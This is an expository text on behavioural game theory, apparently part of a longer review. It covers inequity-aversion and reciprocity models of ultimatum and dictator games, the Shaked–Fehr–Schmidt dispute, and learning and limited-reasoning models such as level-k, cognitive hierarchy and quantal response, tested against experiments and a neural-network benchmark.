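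Both theories consider only who ends up with what. In 1993 the American economist Matthew Rabin had published a model in which people want to be kind to those who treat them kindly and to hurt those who mean them harm. In this model Ben refuses $2 because Ann chose to offer him $2 when she could have offered $5. Whether an act is kind depends on what the person doing it expected to happen, so Ben's utility has to include his beliefs about Ann's beliefs. In ordinary game theory payoffs cannot depend on beliefs, so Rabin used an extension called psychological game theory. Fehr and Schmidt agreed that intentions matter but left them out for simplicity. They pointed out that Rabin's model covered only two-person games and ignored the order of moves.

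Dictator games help to separate these motives. In a dictator game the proposer divides the money and the other player can't refuse. *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2006) reports that dictators give away 10–25% on average, and that the most common gifts are nothing and half. Offers are much higher in ultimatum games, so fear of refusal explains part of the generosity there. Reciprocity can't explain why dictators give anything, since the recipient has done nothing to earn kindness.

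Dislike of inequality can explain why dictators give money away, but Fehr and Schmidt's formula gets the amounts wrong. Each dollar a dictator gives away costs her a dollar and reduces her lead by two, which is worth 2β to her. If β is below 0.5 she should give nothing, and if it is above 0.5 she should give until the shares are equal. In the first such comparison, by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, about 60% of dictators gave something but less than half. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged this failure in their original article and proposed letting each extra dollar of lead bother a dictator more than the last, so that she stops giving once her lead is small enough. Gifts also depend on circumstances that neither version of the formula includes. According to Eckel and Gintis, dictators give less, though still about 15%, when the experiment increases their social distance from the recipient, and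 more when the recipient seems deserving.

Sally Blount had a computer generate the offers and told the responders so, which meant that a low offer revealed nothing about the proposer. They rejected low offers less often than responders who faced a human proposer, although the division was just as unequal. In a version tested by Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick, a responder who refused got nothing but the proposer kept her share, and responders rarely refused. Most people seem to refuse in order to take something away from the proposer, and they accept the money when they can't. Both kinds of theory predict this, because a refusal that leaves the proposer's share alone increases the inequality and punishes no one.

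The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that Fehr himself ran with Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher. Proposers chose between two divisions of ten points. One always gave eight points to the proposer and two to the responder, while the other varied.

| The proposer's alternative to 8:2 | Responders who rejected 8:2 |
|---|---|
| 5 for each | 44% |
| 2 for the proposer, 8 for the responder | 27% |
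| None | 18% |
| 10 for the proposer, nothing for the responder | 9% |

Responders cared about both the proposer's intentions and the outcome. They were nearly five times as likely to refuse the same two points when the proposer had passed over an equal split as when her only alternative was to take everything. Intentions can't explain all the refusals, though, because 18% of responders refused even when the proposer had no choice. Models of social preferences therefore need to include both motives, and probably others. In several experiments, people have also given up money to increase the group's total, which inequity aversion does not predict.

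### Rules that pay elsewhere

Some game theorists think people reject low offers out of a habit learned in everyday bargaining, rather than a taste for fairness. In ordinary life people bargain repeatedly with others who remember them or hear about them, and someone known to accept anything will get very little. Refusing an insulting offer is therefore a good policy, and a person who has followed it since childhood may also apply it in a laboratory, where the other player will never know who refused. *Rationality and Emotions in Ultimatum Bargaining* (Zamir, 2000) attributes a view of this kind to the game theorist Robert Aumann, who held that practically everything people do in the ultimatum game is rational as part of a larger evolutionary game. Zamir did not disagree but had not seen anyone prove it formally.

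Heller and Winter (2015) supply some of the formal theory in *Rule Rationality*. They contrast act rationality, choosing the best action in every situation, with rule rationality, adopting a rule that does well on average over many situations and then following it. Rules save thought, but Heller and Winter are more interested in their use as commitments: people who know that someone follows a rule see no use in pressing for an exception. The paper's examples include a shop that refuses a late return because "it is against our policy" and a craftsman who won't do half a job for half the price because that would be unprofessional.

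In Heller and Winter's simplest example, chance picks one of two games with equal probability. In both games, each player gets 9 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. A player who defects alone gets 9.5 in the first game, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma, and 8.5 in the second, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium there. Players who treat the games separately defect in the first and at best cooperate in the second, so they average no more than 5. Players who treat the two games as one and always cooperate get 9. Neither gains by switching to always defecting, because a lone defector also averages 9, and if either starts to distinguish between the games, the other will see it and defect in both. Heller and Winter find that similar rules can also produce the behaviour observed in ultimatum game experiments.

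The result depends on players being able to observe one another's rules. Heller and Winter show that if they can't, the only equilibria left are those in which everyone chooses the best action in every game. Experimenters take great care to keep responders anonymous, so a responder who refuses $2 gains no reputation. He must be following a habit learned elsewhere, and we would expect him to drop it as he gets used to the laboratory. But the meta-analysis found experienced responders less willing to accept low offers, although a few dozen rounds is a short time to unlearn a lifelong habit.

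It is also unclear how far this explanation competes with the one based on social preferences. Heller and Winter say that emotions, morals and social norms may dictate the rule. If long experience of bargaining has left people prone to anger at low offers, then they do prefer nothing to $2 when they choose. Aumann's argument would explain how they came to have that preference, and Fehr and Schmidt's formula would describe it.

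### Learning that stops short

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson's *Learning to Be Imperfect* offers an explanation that assumes neither a taste for fairness nor a wise rule. Players start with whatever habits they have and gradually adopt whatever earns more money. But the incentive to accept low offers can be too weak to change responders' behaviour, so play may not reach the subgame-perfect outcome, in which responders accept anything.

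Weibull's small version of the game, in which the proposer can offer only $5 or $1, shows why. If 60% of responders refuse $1, a proposer who offers it earns $3.60 on average (0.4 × $9), while one who offers $5 earns $5. Proposers learn to offer $5, and they have no reason to return to $1 unless the proportion of responders who would refuse it falls below four in nine. Once only one proposer in 50 still offers $1, a responder who refuses such offers loses two cents a game on average, which is hardly enough to change a habit. If a few people keep making mistakes, or newcomers keep bringing in the habit of refusing, this can outweigh what responders learn from so small a loss. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson argue that responders are likely to make more mistakes than proposers, because their mistakes cost less, and that learning then readily ends in a Nash equilibrium that is not subgame-perfect.

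Proposers, at least, learn. Zamir reports that in the tenth round of the four-country experiment, the most common offer in each country was also the one that earned proposers the most, given how often responders there refused. Japan had two most common offers, one of which was the most profitable. He also remembers a student in Jerusalem who understood backward induction but had not learned from the refusals. The student had earned nothing by the end of a session and complained that everyone else was stupid to turn down money.

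Winter and Zamir then tried to change what proposers would learn. They mixed computer programs with the human players for 50 or 70 rounds of a game over 100 points, and didn't tell most groups. Some programs made and accepted low offers. Others offered close to half and rejected offers much below half.

| Range of the programs' offers and demands | Human players | Average human offer, last ten rounds | Most common |
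|---|---|---|---|
| No programs | 20 | 42 | 40 |
| 23–26 points | 20 | 33 | 30 |
| 13–16 points | 20 | 29 | 20 |
| 46–49 points | 18 | 49 | 50 |

In further sessions the experimenters told participants that they might be matched with a computer program, and the results did not differ significantly. A sharing norm that changes so much within an hour or two cannot be very deep. But the offers are better evidence about proposers than about responders. A selfish proposer who meets more people willing to accept 25 points should offer less, as Fehr and Schmidt's model also predicts.

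The learning explanation works best where low offers are rare, because responders then lose almost nothing by refusing them. It has more trouble with the experiment that varied the alternatives to 8:2, where responders refused two points much more often when the proposer could have offered five. Slow learning about money does not explain this difference unless responders arrived with a habit of judging other people's motives.

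### Can one game's parameters predict another?

Binmore and Avner Shaked, who had worked together on the two-round game over 100 pence, became the sharpest critics of Fehr and Schmidt's model. Shaked began the dispute in 2005 by emailing a pamphlet to more than 300 game theorists. Much of the argument is about the numbers in the table of responders above and whether they had really predicted anything outside the ultimatum game.

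The most important case was the public-good game. Each of four players has some money and can put any part of it into a common pot, and every dollar in the pot pays 50 cents to each player. If everyone puts in everything, they all double their money, but a selfish player puts in nothing. In the last round of the game, about 73% of participants put in nothing. When players can pay to punish one another afterwards, about 80% put in everything. Fehr and Schmidt said that the population they had fitted to the ultimatum game was roughly consistent with both results. Without punishment, one player with a β below 0.5 is enough to prevent cooperation, and only 2.6% of groups contain no such player (0.4⁴). With punishment, cooperation needs only some players who dislike being ahead enough to contribute and dislike being behind enough to punish those who don't. Fehr and Schmidt calculated that 61%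 of groups would have them.

Shaked (2006), in *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory*, objected that the ultimatum game data do not determine these numbers. A proposer who offers half shows only that her β is at least 0.5, yet Fehr and Schmidt gave all such people a β of 0.6. In the punishment experiment, each dollar in the pot paid 40 cents to each player, so a player contributes willingly only if her β is at least 0.6. A β of 0.55 would fit the ultimatum offers just as well, but then no group would meet the condition. Ultimatum data collected separately from proposers and responders also cannot show whether the people who hate being behind are the same people who hate being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that they are, and the 61% depends on that assumption.

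Shaked concluded that Fehr and Schmidt had chosen the numbers knowing the results of the other games. At most, they had found a population that fits several sets of data, a much weaker result than predicting one set from another. He added that the model predicted that almost everyone would contribute nothing in the game without punishment, but more than a quarter of people contributed something. In three later articles on employment contracts, Fehr and Schmidt used a different population, in which 60% are selfish and the other 40% have an α of 2 and a β of 0.6.

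Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied to a later version of this criticism by Binmore and Shaked. They wrote that they had never claimed the ultimatum game determined a unique population, and that they had called their original comparison "rather crude". They had simplified the population for the contract articles because four types made the mathematics very tedious, and they had used the same two types in all three. They also argued that their main results did not depend on the proportions of each type. The market with competing proposers ends the same way whatever the players' tastes. The model also implies that promising a bonus that nobody can force the employer to pay always does better than paying a generous wage in advance and hoping for hard work. In the experiment, 88% chose the contract with a bonus. Average effort was 5.2, close to the predicted 5.4, and the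 average bonus was 10.4, above the predicted 6.2.

They also criticized Binmore and Shaked's alternative, that people bring social norms into the laboratory and keep to them if the result is close to a Nash equilibrium. Every division in the ultimatum game is a Nash equilibrium outcome, so without a theory of which norm applies, this account fits any result. That objection is fair, but the vagueness of the alternative doesn't make Fehr and Schmidt's numbers better founded. Shaked was right about what the ultimatum data could establish, and the reply is mostly that nobody had claimed more.

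In their short rejoinder, *Experimental Economics*, Binmore and Shaked noted that neither Fehr and Schmidt nor Eckel and Gintis had disputed their facts, and wrote that "social preferences and social norms are real phenomena". By then the two sides agreed that many people care about more than money, but disagreed about whether anyone had measured what else they care about.

Fehr and Schmidt had proposed a better test in 1999, which was to estimate each person's α and β in one game and see whether they predict what the same person does in others. Experimenters have since had the same people play an ultimatum game, a dictator game, a public-good game and a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. The model predicted group behaviour reasonably well and individual behaviour much less well. How readily people refused low offers was a poor predictor of how much they gave away or cooperated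 in the other games. This counts against the idea that α and β describe a stable dislike of inequality that people carry from game to game. Anger at the proposer, or a habit of not giving way, would produce the same refusals without making anyone more generous.

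## How can limited reasoning be written into a game-theoretic model?

Fairness models assume perfect reasoning, so they don't describe the bargainers who never looked at the last sum on the screen. To predict what such people will offer, a theorist has to replace perfect reasoning with an equally precise account of how they reason. In some models, players have wrong beliefs about one another, and in others they make mistakes. Either change can be combined with selfish or unselfish payoffs.

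### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In one game, each player writes down a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. Guessing more than 66.7 makes no sense, since the target can't be higher than that even if everybody writes 100. If all the players see this, nobody goes above 66.7, so the target can't exceed 44.4. Repeating the argument lowers the ceiling to 29.6, and eventually to 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to write 0, because if anyone writes a positive number, the player with the highest guess is above the target and would do better to lower it.

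The level-k model stops this reasoning after a few steps. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and picks a number at random, so level-0 guesses average 50. A level-1 player believes that everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50, which is 33.3. A level-2 player believes that everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. A level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k, which first falls below 1 at level 10. The model keeps the assumption that players from level 1 up choose the best action given their beliefs, but drops the assumption that those beliefs are correct, because each player thinks that all the others reason exactly one step less than she does.

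John Maynard Keynes described this kind of thinking in 1936. He compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest, and he thought that some people reasoned four or five steps deep about one another's guesses. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, measured how many steps of this reasoning people actually take. Four groups, 67 people in all, played the two-thirds version of the guessing game for a prize of 20 marks, about $13. Other groups played with a multiplier of one half or four thirds.

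In the first round of the two-thirds game, the average guess was 36.7. Nobody chose 0, and 10% of players chose more than 67, which can't be better than choosing 66.7. Almost half of the guesses were between 30 and 37 or between 20 and 25, near the level-1 and level-2 predictions, and few fell between those two ranges. At most a tenth of players reasoned at level 3 or higher.

The other multipliers provide another test of the rule, because it predicts different guesses for each. Levels 1 and 2 should guess 25 and 12.5 when the multiplier is one half, and 66.7 and 88.9 when it is four thirds. In each version, guesses clustered around the predicted numbers more than chance would explain. Nagel also checked whether people started from 100, as someone who rules out impossible guesses would, and found that 50 fit most of them better.

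A player who reasons at a low level may be capable of reasoning further. The best guess in Nagel's two-thirds groups was about 25, so a player who worked out the equilibrium and guessed 0 would have lost to one who stopped at level 2. Someone who guesses 22 may be unable to think further or may doubt that others will, just as a selfish Ann may offer $5 because she expects Ben to refuse a smaller offer.

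The model also depends on what level-0 players do. In the guessing game, 50 is an obvious starting point, but a bargaining game with several rounds may not have an obvious one, so the modeller has to choose.

### What happens with practice

Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw all the guesses after each round. The median guess fell quickly in the four groups that played the two-thirds version.

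| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33 | 29 | 14 | 10 |
| B | 35 | 17 | 9 | 3 |
| C | 28 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| D | 33 | 20 | 12.5 | 8 |

Nagel found no sign that practice taught people to reason more deeply. If we take the previous round's average as the starting point instead of 50, the most common choice in every round was still about two steps below it, and the guesses fell because the starting point fell.

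Nagel explained the change with a learning rule that doesn't require players to predict what others will do. Each player considers whether her last guess was too far below the starting point or not far enough, and corrects for that in the next round. Suppose she guessed 40 in the first round, when the starting point was 50, and the average was 36, so the target was 24. Her guess was 0.8 times the starting point, and 0.48 times would have been right. Under the rule, her next guess should be less than 0.8 times the new starting point of 36. About 73% of players' adjustments were in the predicted direction.

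Other learning models differ in what people take from experience. In reinforcement models, people repeat whatever has paid off, as in Gale, Binmore and Samuelson's explanation of rejections. In belief models, they choose the best response to what others have done so far. Unlike Nash equilibrium and level-k, all of these models describe how play changes over time. They can explain why a group that starts far from equilibrium may approach it, but the starting point has to come from outside the model.

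### A hierarchy of thinkers

A level-3 player in the guessing game believes that everyone else is at level 2. Real groups also contain people who think less than that, and a clever player would allow for them. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) includes this in its model. Step-0 players choose at random. A player who does k steps of thinking knows the relative numbers of players who do fewer steps, and chooses the best response to that mixture. But she believes that nobody thinks as much as she does. Camerer and colleagues justify this assumption with evidence that people are overconfident about their relative skill.

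To say how many players do each number of steps, they used the Poisson distribution. The share of players who do k steps is

f(k) = e^(−τ) · τ^k / k!

Here τ (tau) is the average number of steps and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The formula implies that the share of players who reason k steps is τ/k times the share who reason k − 1 steps, so this ratio falls as k rises. That fits the idea that long chains of reasoning overload people's memory.

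If players do an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning, 22.3% do none and 33.5% do one. A step-2 player assumes everyone else is at step 0 or step 1, so she thinks 40% of the others are at step 0 (22.3 / 55.8) and 60% are at step 1. She expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7. The same calculation for higher steps gives the following.

| Steps of thinking | Share of players | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy | Guess in level-k |
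|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 26.7 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 13% | 23.9 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 5% | 22.8 | 9.9 |

The average guess in this population is about 33.5, so the winning guess is about 22.3. In the cognitive hierarchy model, players who think more guess closer to the winning number because they ignore fewer of the other players. In the level-k model, thinking beyond the second level makes a player's guess worse.

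Camerer and colleagues estimated τ, the average number of steps of thinking, from guessing games with many kinds of people, and most of their estimates were between 1 and 3. In the two-thirds game, 20 chief executives guessed 38 on average and 33 people in their eighties guessed 37, both about one step of thinking. Portfolio managers guessed 24 (2.8 steps) and game theorists 19 (3.7 steps). When the researchers multiplied the prize by four in a similar game, the estimate roughly doubled. τ therefore varies with the players and the stakes, but the median estimate across 60 games of other kinds was 1.55, and the researchers suggested 1.5 as a reasonable value for a new game.

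The same model explains why people sometimes reach equilibrium at the first attempt. Suppose each member of a large group must decide, at the same time and without talking, whether to enter a market with room for 30% of them. Entrants get $1 each if there is room for all of them and nothing otherwise, while those who stay out get 50 cents. In equilibrium, about 30% enter. In experiments of this kind, the number of entrants tracks the market's capacity so closely that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote, "to a psychologist, it looks like magic".

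With an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning, the cognitive hierarchy model predicts entry fairly close to the market's capacity. In a small market, half of the step-0 players enter. Step-1 players expect half of the group to enter, which is too many for the market, so they stay out. Step-2 players expect 20% to enter (half of the 40% they think are at step 0), so they enter. Players who do more steps expect too many entrants and stay out. In total, about 36% of the group enters. When the market has room for 70%, the same reasoning leads about 64% to enter. The players who think further partly correct for the others, as if they were moving after them. The model still predicts too many entrants in small markets and too few in large ones, and the same errors appear in the experiments.

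The model makes one prediction for each game, so it can indicate which of several equilibria is more likely. Suppose that each person in a group can take a safe 40 cents or join a project that pays each member a dollar if everyone joins and nothing otherwise. Everyone joining and everyone taking the safe money are both equilibria, whatever the size of the group. In a pair, a step-1 player thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will join, so she expects to make 50 cents by joining, and does so. In a group of three, she thinks there is only a 25% chance that both others will join, so she takes the 40 cents. Players who do more steps make the same choices. The model predicts that 89% of people join in pairs and only 11% in threes. In experiments, larger groups do end up with the worse equilibrium more often.

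The cognitive hierarchy model fits some games badly. In three of the games that Camerer and colleagues examined, many participants chose an equilibrium strategy that no number of reasoning steps can reach.

### Forgetting what other people know

People may also predict correctly what others will do but miss what those actions reveal. In 2005, Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed cursed equilibrium for games with private information, where one party knows something the other does not. Players in this model know how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know.

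For example, suppose half of all used cars are good and worth $3,000 to a buyer, and the other half are bad and worth $1,000. Only the owners know which is which. At a price of $1,500 the owners of bad cars sell and the owners of good cars don't, so a buyer with correct beliefs would refuse to buy. A fully cursed buyer knows that half the owners will sell at that price, but doesn't connect this with the quality of their cars. He values the car at the average of $2,000, buys it and loses $500. Eyster and Rabin's model uses a number between 0 and 1 to measure how cursed people are, and at 0 it gives the ordinary equilibrium. Level-k players could make the same error, but cursed equilibrium explains it without assuming that people misjudge how often others will sell.

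When only two people play the guessing game, many of them fail to optimise, and wrong beliefs of either kind can't explain this. With two players, two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower guess. If the guesses are 20 and 50, the target is 23.3 and the player who said 20 wins. A guess of 0 can never lose, so anyone who optimises should choose it (or another number that is sure to do as well). Camerer and colleagues report that more people choose 0 in this game than in the three-player version, but not nearly as many as their model predicts. Students at the California Institute of Technology guessed 22 on average, with 0 the most common choice. Students at a nearby community college guessed 54 on average, about what random guessing would give.

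### Mistakes that depend on their cost

Psychologists found that people asked which of two lights was brighter were seldom wrong when the difference was large, and did little better than chance when it was tiny. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, applied this pattern to games. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best. They know how often the others make mistakes and take this into account. The model therefore drops optimisation and keeps correct beliefs, the reverse of level-k and the cognitive hierarchy.

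Most applications use the logit formula, which Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, explain with a choice between two actions. If the actions A and B have expected payoffs π_A and π_B, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = e^(λπ_A) / (e^(λπ_A) + e^(λπ_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(π_A − π_B)))

With more than two actions, the denominator has a term for each. The precision, λ (lambda), determines how strongly people respond to differences in payoff. At a precision of 0, they choose at random. If A is worth a dollar more than B, they choose A 55% of the time at a precision of 0.2, 73% at 1 and 88% at 2. As the precision grows without limit, the probability of choosing the better action approaches 100%, and the quantal response equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium. Precision depends on the unit of payoff, so λ is 100 times as large when payoffs are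 measured in dollars as when they are measured in cents.

The formula quantifies Güth and Kocher's argument that rejections in the ultimatum game are not simply mistakes. At a precision of 1, a selfish Ben refuses $2 only 12% of the time. Lower precision raises that figure, but never above half, while real responders refuse such offers more often than not. Adding a dislike of inequality accounts for these refusals. With Fehr and Schmidt's α of 1, accepting $2 is worth −4 to Ben, and he refuses it 98% of the time at the same precision. He accepts $4 in 88% of cases, so combining error with a dislike of inequality also explains why the same person might occasionally refuse a fair-looking offer.

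In games where both players choose at once, each player's choice probabilities depend on the other's, so the analyst has to find probabilities that are consistent with each other. In one version of matching pennies, for example, Row chooses Top or Bottom and Column chooses Left or Right. Row gets 9 at Top-Left and 1 at Bottom-Right, Column gets 1 at Top-Right and Bottom-Left, and all other payoffs are zero.

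In the Nash equilibrium, each player must make the other indifferent between their two actions, or the other would always choose the better one and become easy to exploit. If Column plays Left with probability p, Row's expected payoff is 9p from Top and 1 − p from Bottom, and these are equal when p is 0.1. Column earns 1 by playing Left when Row plays Bottom, or Right when Row plays Top, so Row must play Top half of the time. Row's prize of 9 therefore affects only how often Column plays Left, not how often Row plays Top, which most people find strange at first.

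At a precision of 1, the logit solution is that Row plays Top about 89% of the time and Column plays Left about 31%. Each probability follows from the other. If Column plays Left 31.3% of the time, Row's expected payoff is 2.82 from Top and 0.69 from Bottom. The difference of 2.13 gives Top a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−2.13)), or 89%. If Row plays Top 89.3% of the time, Column's expected payoff is 0.107 from Left and 0.893 from Right. The difference of 0.786 in favour of Right gives Left a probability of 31%.

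| Precision | Row plays Top | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 48% |
| 1 | 89% | 31% |
| 5 | 70% | 12% |
| Unlimited (Nash) | 50% | 10% |

Column loses little by playing Left too often, because Column's stakes are only 1. But Row can collect 9 from each of those errors, so Row plays Top most of the time. As Column's play becomes more precise, Left becomes rarer and Top loses its advantage.

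In an experiment published in 1995, Jack Ochs used this game with 4 in place of 9. In the Nash equilibrium, Row still plays Top half of the time, and Column plays Left 20% of the time. Turocy (2016) recalculated the logit solution that best fits each part of the experiment in *Doing statistical game theory*.

| Rounds | Top: played | Top: logit | Left: played | Left: logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
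| 1–16 | 53% | 62% | 37% | 38% |
| 17–32 | 57% | 61% | 39% | 41% |
| 33–48 | 61% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| 49–52 | 46% | 50% | 29% | 20% |

In the first 48 rounds, Row played Top and Column played Left more often than in the Nash equilibrium, as quantal response predicts. The predicted sizes of these departures match the data well in rounds 33–48 but less well at the start. In the last four rounds, Column played Left 29% of the time, which made Top the more profitable choice for Row, but Row chose it less than half of the time. The logit model can't produce that at any precision, so its best fit for those rounds is the Nash equilibrium. Four rounds are weak evidence, but the best-fitting precision also changed from one part of the experiment to the next, first falling slightly and then doubling, which is more troubling.

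The same precision can sometimes predict behavior in different games. Goeree and colleagues use a value of 0.4 for two experiments by Russell Cooper and others. In a prisoner's dilemma, this value predicts that about 22% of people cooperate, and 20–25% did in the later rounds. In the other game, two players each choose to insist or give way. If only one insists, that player gets 6 and the other gets 2. Otherwise, both get nothing. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, each player gives way 25% of the time. The logit model predicts about 40%, and people gave way 37% of the time. Goeree and colleagues warn that there is no general reason to expect the same precision to work for different people and payments.

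Small mistakes can also have large effects. In the traveller's dilemma, two people each claim a sum within a set range. Both receive the lower claim, and the higher claimant pays the lower one a bonus. Each person does best by claiming just less than the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim the minimum. But if the bonus is small, claiming too much costs little, so people will sometimes do it, which gives others a reason to claim more too. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, note that in some versions of the game nearly all choices in the logit equilibrium are near the top of the range. A quantal response equilibrium can therefore be far from the Nash equilibrium, not just scattered around it. Researchers have used the same idea to explain why people vote.

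People may both make mistakes and misjudge one another. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) combines the two ideas in a model where players differ in precision and underestimate the precision of others. The cognitive hierarchy model is a special case. In the paper's experiments, players made a mistake less often when it would lower their payoff more, and in some games they also underestimated their opponents' reasoning. Each addition brings the model closer to real behaviour but gives the researcher another parameter to adjust.

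### Can such a model fit anything?

Friedman and Mauersberger observe that researchers often judge other models against quantal response equilibrium, so it matters how much we can learn from its good fit. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the model in its general form can fit any behaviour in any single game.

Their argument describes mistakes in another way. A player adds a random disturbance to the payoff of each action and then picks the action with the highest total. The disturbances average zero and may represent calculation errors, or tastes that the experimenter doesn't know about. If the disturbances are independent and all come from one distribution of a particular shape, the logit formula follows, but the general theory doesn't require this.

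Suppose action A pays 1 and action B pays 2. B's disturbance is always 0. A's disturbance is +2 nine times in ten and −18 the other time, so it also averages zero. Nine times in ten, A seems to be worth 3 and the player chooses it, though B pays twice as much. Different numbers can produce any other frequency. Haile and colleagues showed that disturbances can produce any choice frequencies for every player and every action at once. The disturbances can be independent if their distributions differ between actions, or identically distributed if they may depend on each other.

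They did not regard this as an argument against quantal response itself, but it means that any success in predicting a game comes from the researcher's assumptions about the disturbances. Nash equilibrium is also a limiting case of the logit model, so when the precision parameter is free to vary, the logit model can't fit worse than Nash equilibrium, and a somewhat better fit is weak evidence for it.

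Goeree and colleagues replied in their 2005 article, having seen an earlier draft, by stating what any sensible model of mistakes should satisfy. They proposed four conditions:

- Every action has some chance of being the one a player chooses.
- Small changes in payoffs lead to small changes in behaviour.
- If an action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, people choose it more often.
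- People choose an action with a higher expected payoff more often than one with a lower payoff.

The last condition rules out the example with A and B. In the matching pennies game with the prize of 9, the conditions allow only outcomes in which Row plays Top at least half of the time and Column plays Left between 10% and 50% of the time. These make up a fifth of all combinations (0.5 × 0.4). With Ochs's prize of 4, the range for Left is 20% to 50%, and the conditions allow 15% of combinations. Play was inside this region in the first three parts of the experiment and outside it in the last. Goeree and colleagues also proved that, under these conditions, raising Row's prize in a similar game makes Row play Top more often. The Nash equilibrium predicts no change, but several experiments have found the increase.

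The restrictions rule out more in some games than in others. In the prisoner's dilemma they allow any rate of cooperation below half, as Goeree and colleagues acknowledge in their later primer, so a good fit there is little evidence for the model. A better test is whether the model fits several games with the same value of the precision parameter.

Haile and colleagues suggested tests of that kind, which assume that the disturbances stay the same when the game changes. In one, the experimenter changes the payoffs and sorts a player's actions by how much their expected payoffs improved. The player must then choose from the most improved actions at least as often as before. In another, the experimenter removes some of a player's actions, and the player must then choose each remaining action at least as often as before. The second test is difficult to arrange because opponents may change their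 own play in response, so Haile and colleagues proposed using opponents whose payoffs don't depend on what the player does.

These restrictions can be wrong. Goeree and colleagues point out that a 25-cent error is unlikely when people are choosing between pennies and common when they are choosing between hundreds of dollars, so disturbances probably grow with the stakes. They also show that players need not choose better-paying actions more often if some actions are harder to judge than others. Suppose three actions pay 1, 2 and 3, and the disturbance to the worst one varies far more than the rest. The player will choose the worst action about half of the time and the middle one almost never. In a 2003 study of other versions of matching pennies, the same three economists had to reject independent, identical disturbances. They could fit the results only by adding an aversion to risk, which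 also made the model more flexible.

M equilibrium, which Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis proposed in 2018, uses no formula for mistakes. It requires that people choose an action more often the better they believe it to be, and that their beliefs rank the actions correctly, but the beliefs can otherwise be wrong. In the matching pennies game with the prize of 9, Row may think that Column plays Left 45% of the time when the true figure is 15%, because Top is the better action either way. The model has no precision to estimate, and it predicts a region instead of a point. For this game the region is the same one that the four conditions allow, with Top played at least half of the time and Left between 10% and 50%. An experimenter can see at once whether play falls outside it. But the model doesn't predict where inside the region play will fall, so a researcher who wants a definite number still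 needs something like the logit formula and a value for the precision.

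## How well do these models predict what people choose?

Researchers usually test a model of limited reasoning on games they have picked for the purpose. McKelvey and Palfrey, for example, once chose a game because they expected Nash equilibrium to perform at its worst there. A good fit in such games is weak evidence that a model would predict choices well in a game picked at random, and until recently nobody had tested such predictions on more than a few hundred games.

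### Choices in 2,416 games

*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,208 computer-generated payoff tables for two players with two actions each. Each table was played from both sides, which makes 2,416 games. The 4,673 participants, Americans recruited online, each played 20 games once, with a new anonymous opponent every time. They learned nothing about the results until the end, so all 93,460 decisions, about 39 per game, count as initial play.

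One of the games paid the following numbers of points, worth a cent each.

| | Opponent chooses C | Opponent chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A | 17 for you, 20 for the opponent | 30 for you, 7 for the opponent |
| You choose B | 34 for you, 2 for the opponent | 15 for you, 2 for the opponent |

The Nash equilibrium prediction for this game is that everybody picks B. If you chose A, your opponent would do best with C, and against C you would earn 34 from B but only 17 from A. A level-1 player thinks C and D are equally likely, so she expects 23.5 points from A and 24.5 from B. If she makes mistakes more often when they lose her fewer points, as in the logit formula, she chooses B only slightly more than half of the time. If she is also averse to risk, she may prefer A, because its payoffs of 17 and 30 are closer together than B's payoffs of 15 and 34.

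To score the models, Zhu and colleagues needed to know how predictable the choices were. They trained a neural network, a flexible program with no theory of games built in, to predict from the eight payoffs what share of people would choose A. They tested it on games that it had not seen in training. A model's completeness is how far it gets from random guessing to the accuracy of this network:

completeness = (error of random guessing − error of the model) / (error of random guessing − error of the network)

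In an earlier version of the study, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) report average squared errors of 0.0875 for guessing 50% in every game, 0.0073 for the network and 0.0218 for a level-1 model with noise and risk aversion. The level-1 model's completeness is therefore (0.0875 − 0.0218) / (0.0875 − 0.0073), or 82%. Zhu and colleagues average this figure with a similar one based on the share of variation that each model explains, which here is also 82%.

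The square roots of these errors are easier to read, because they show by roughly how many percentage points a model's prediction misses.

| Model | Typical error in points | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.6 | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 40.3 | 24% |
| Quantal response equilibrium with risk aversion | 15.8 | 78% |
| Level 1 with noise and risk aversion | 14.8 | 82% |
| Level 2 with noise, risk aversion and a separate belief about the opponent's noise | 13.5 | 86% |
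| The same ingredients, with values that vary by game | 9.8 | 97% |
| Neural network | 8.5 | 100% |

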